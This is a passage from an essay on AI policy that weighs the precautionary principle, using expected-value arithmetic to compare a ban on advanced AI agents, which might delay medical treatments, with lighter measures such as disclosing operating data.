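The main objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced agents might delay medical treatments, which could also lead to many deaths. Druzin and colleagues report that critics of AI safety laws make a similar point about lost benefits, and that an industry group called the dangers one Californian bill was meant to address "speculative fiction".

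Suppose a ban would cause two million deaths by delaying treatments, but would remove a one in 1,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people. The ban would save an expected eight million lives, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 10,000, it would save an expected 800,000 lives, fewer than the two million lost. Nobody can say which probability is closer to the truth, and the precautionary principle doesn't supply one.

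Supporters of a ban can reply that extinction, unlike a ban, can't be reversed and would prevent all future generations from existing. This is a good reason to give extinction more weight than the calculation does. But the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment are also irreversible, so a government would still have to decide how much more weight to give extinction.

The objection is much weaker against measures that do little harm. If disclosing operating data caused no deaths and reduced the chance of extinction by 1% of its current level, it would save an expected 80,000 lives at the higher probability and 8,000 at the lower one. A government could therefore justify disclosure without settling the dispute about probabilities, but it could not justify a ban in the same way.
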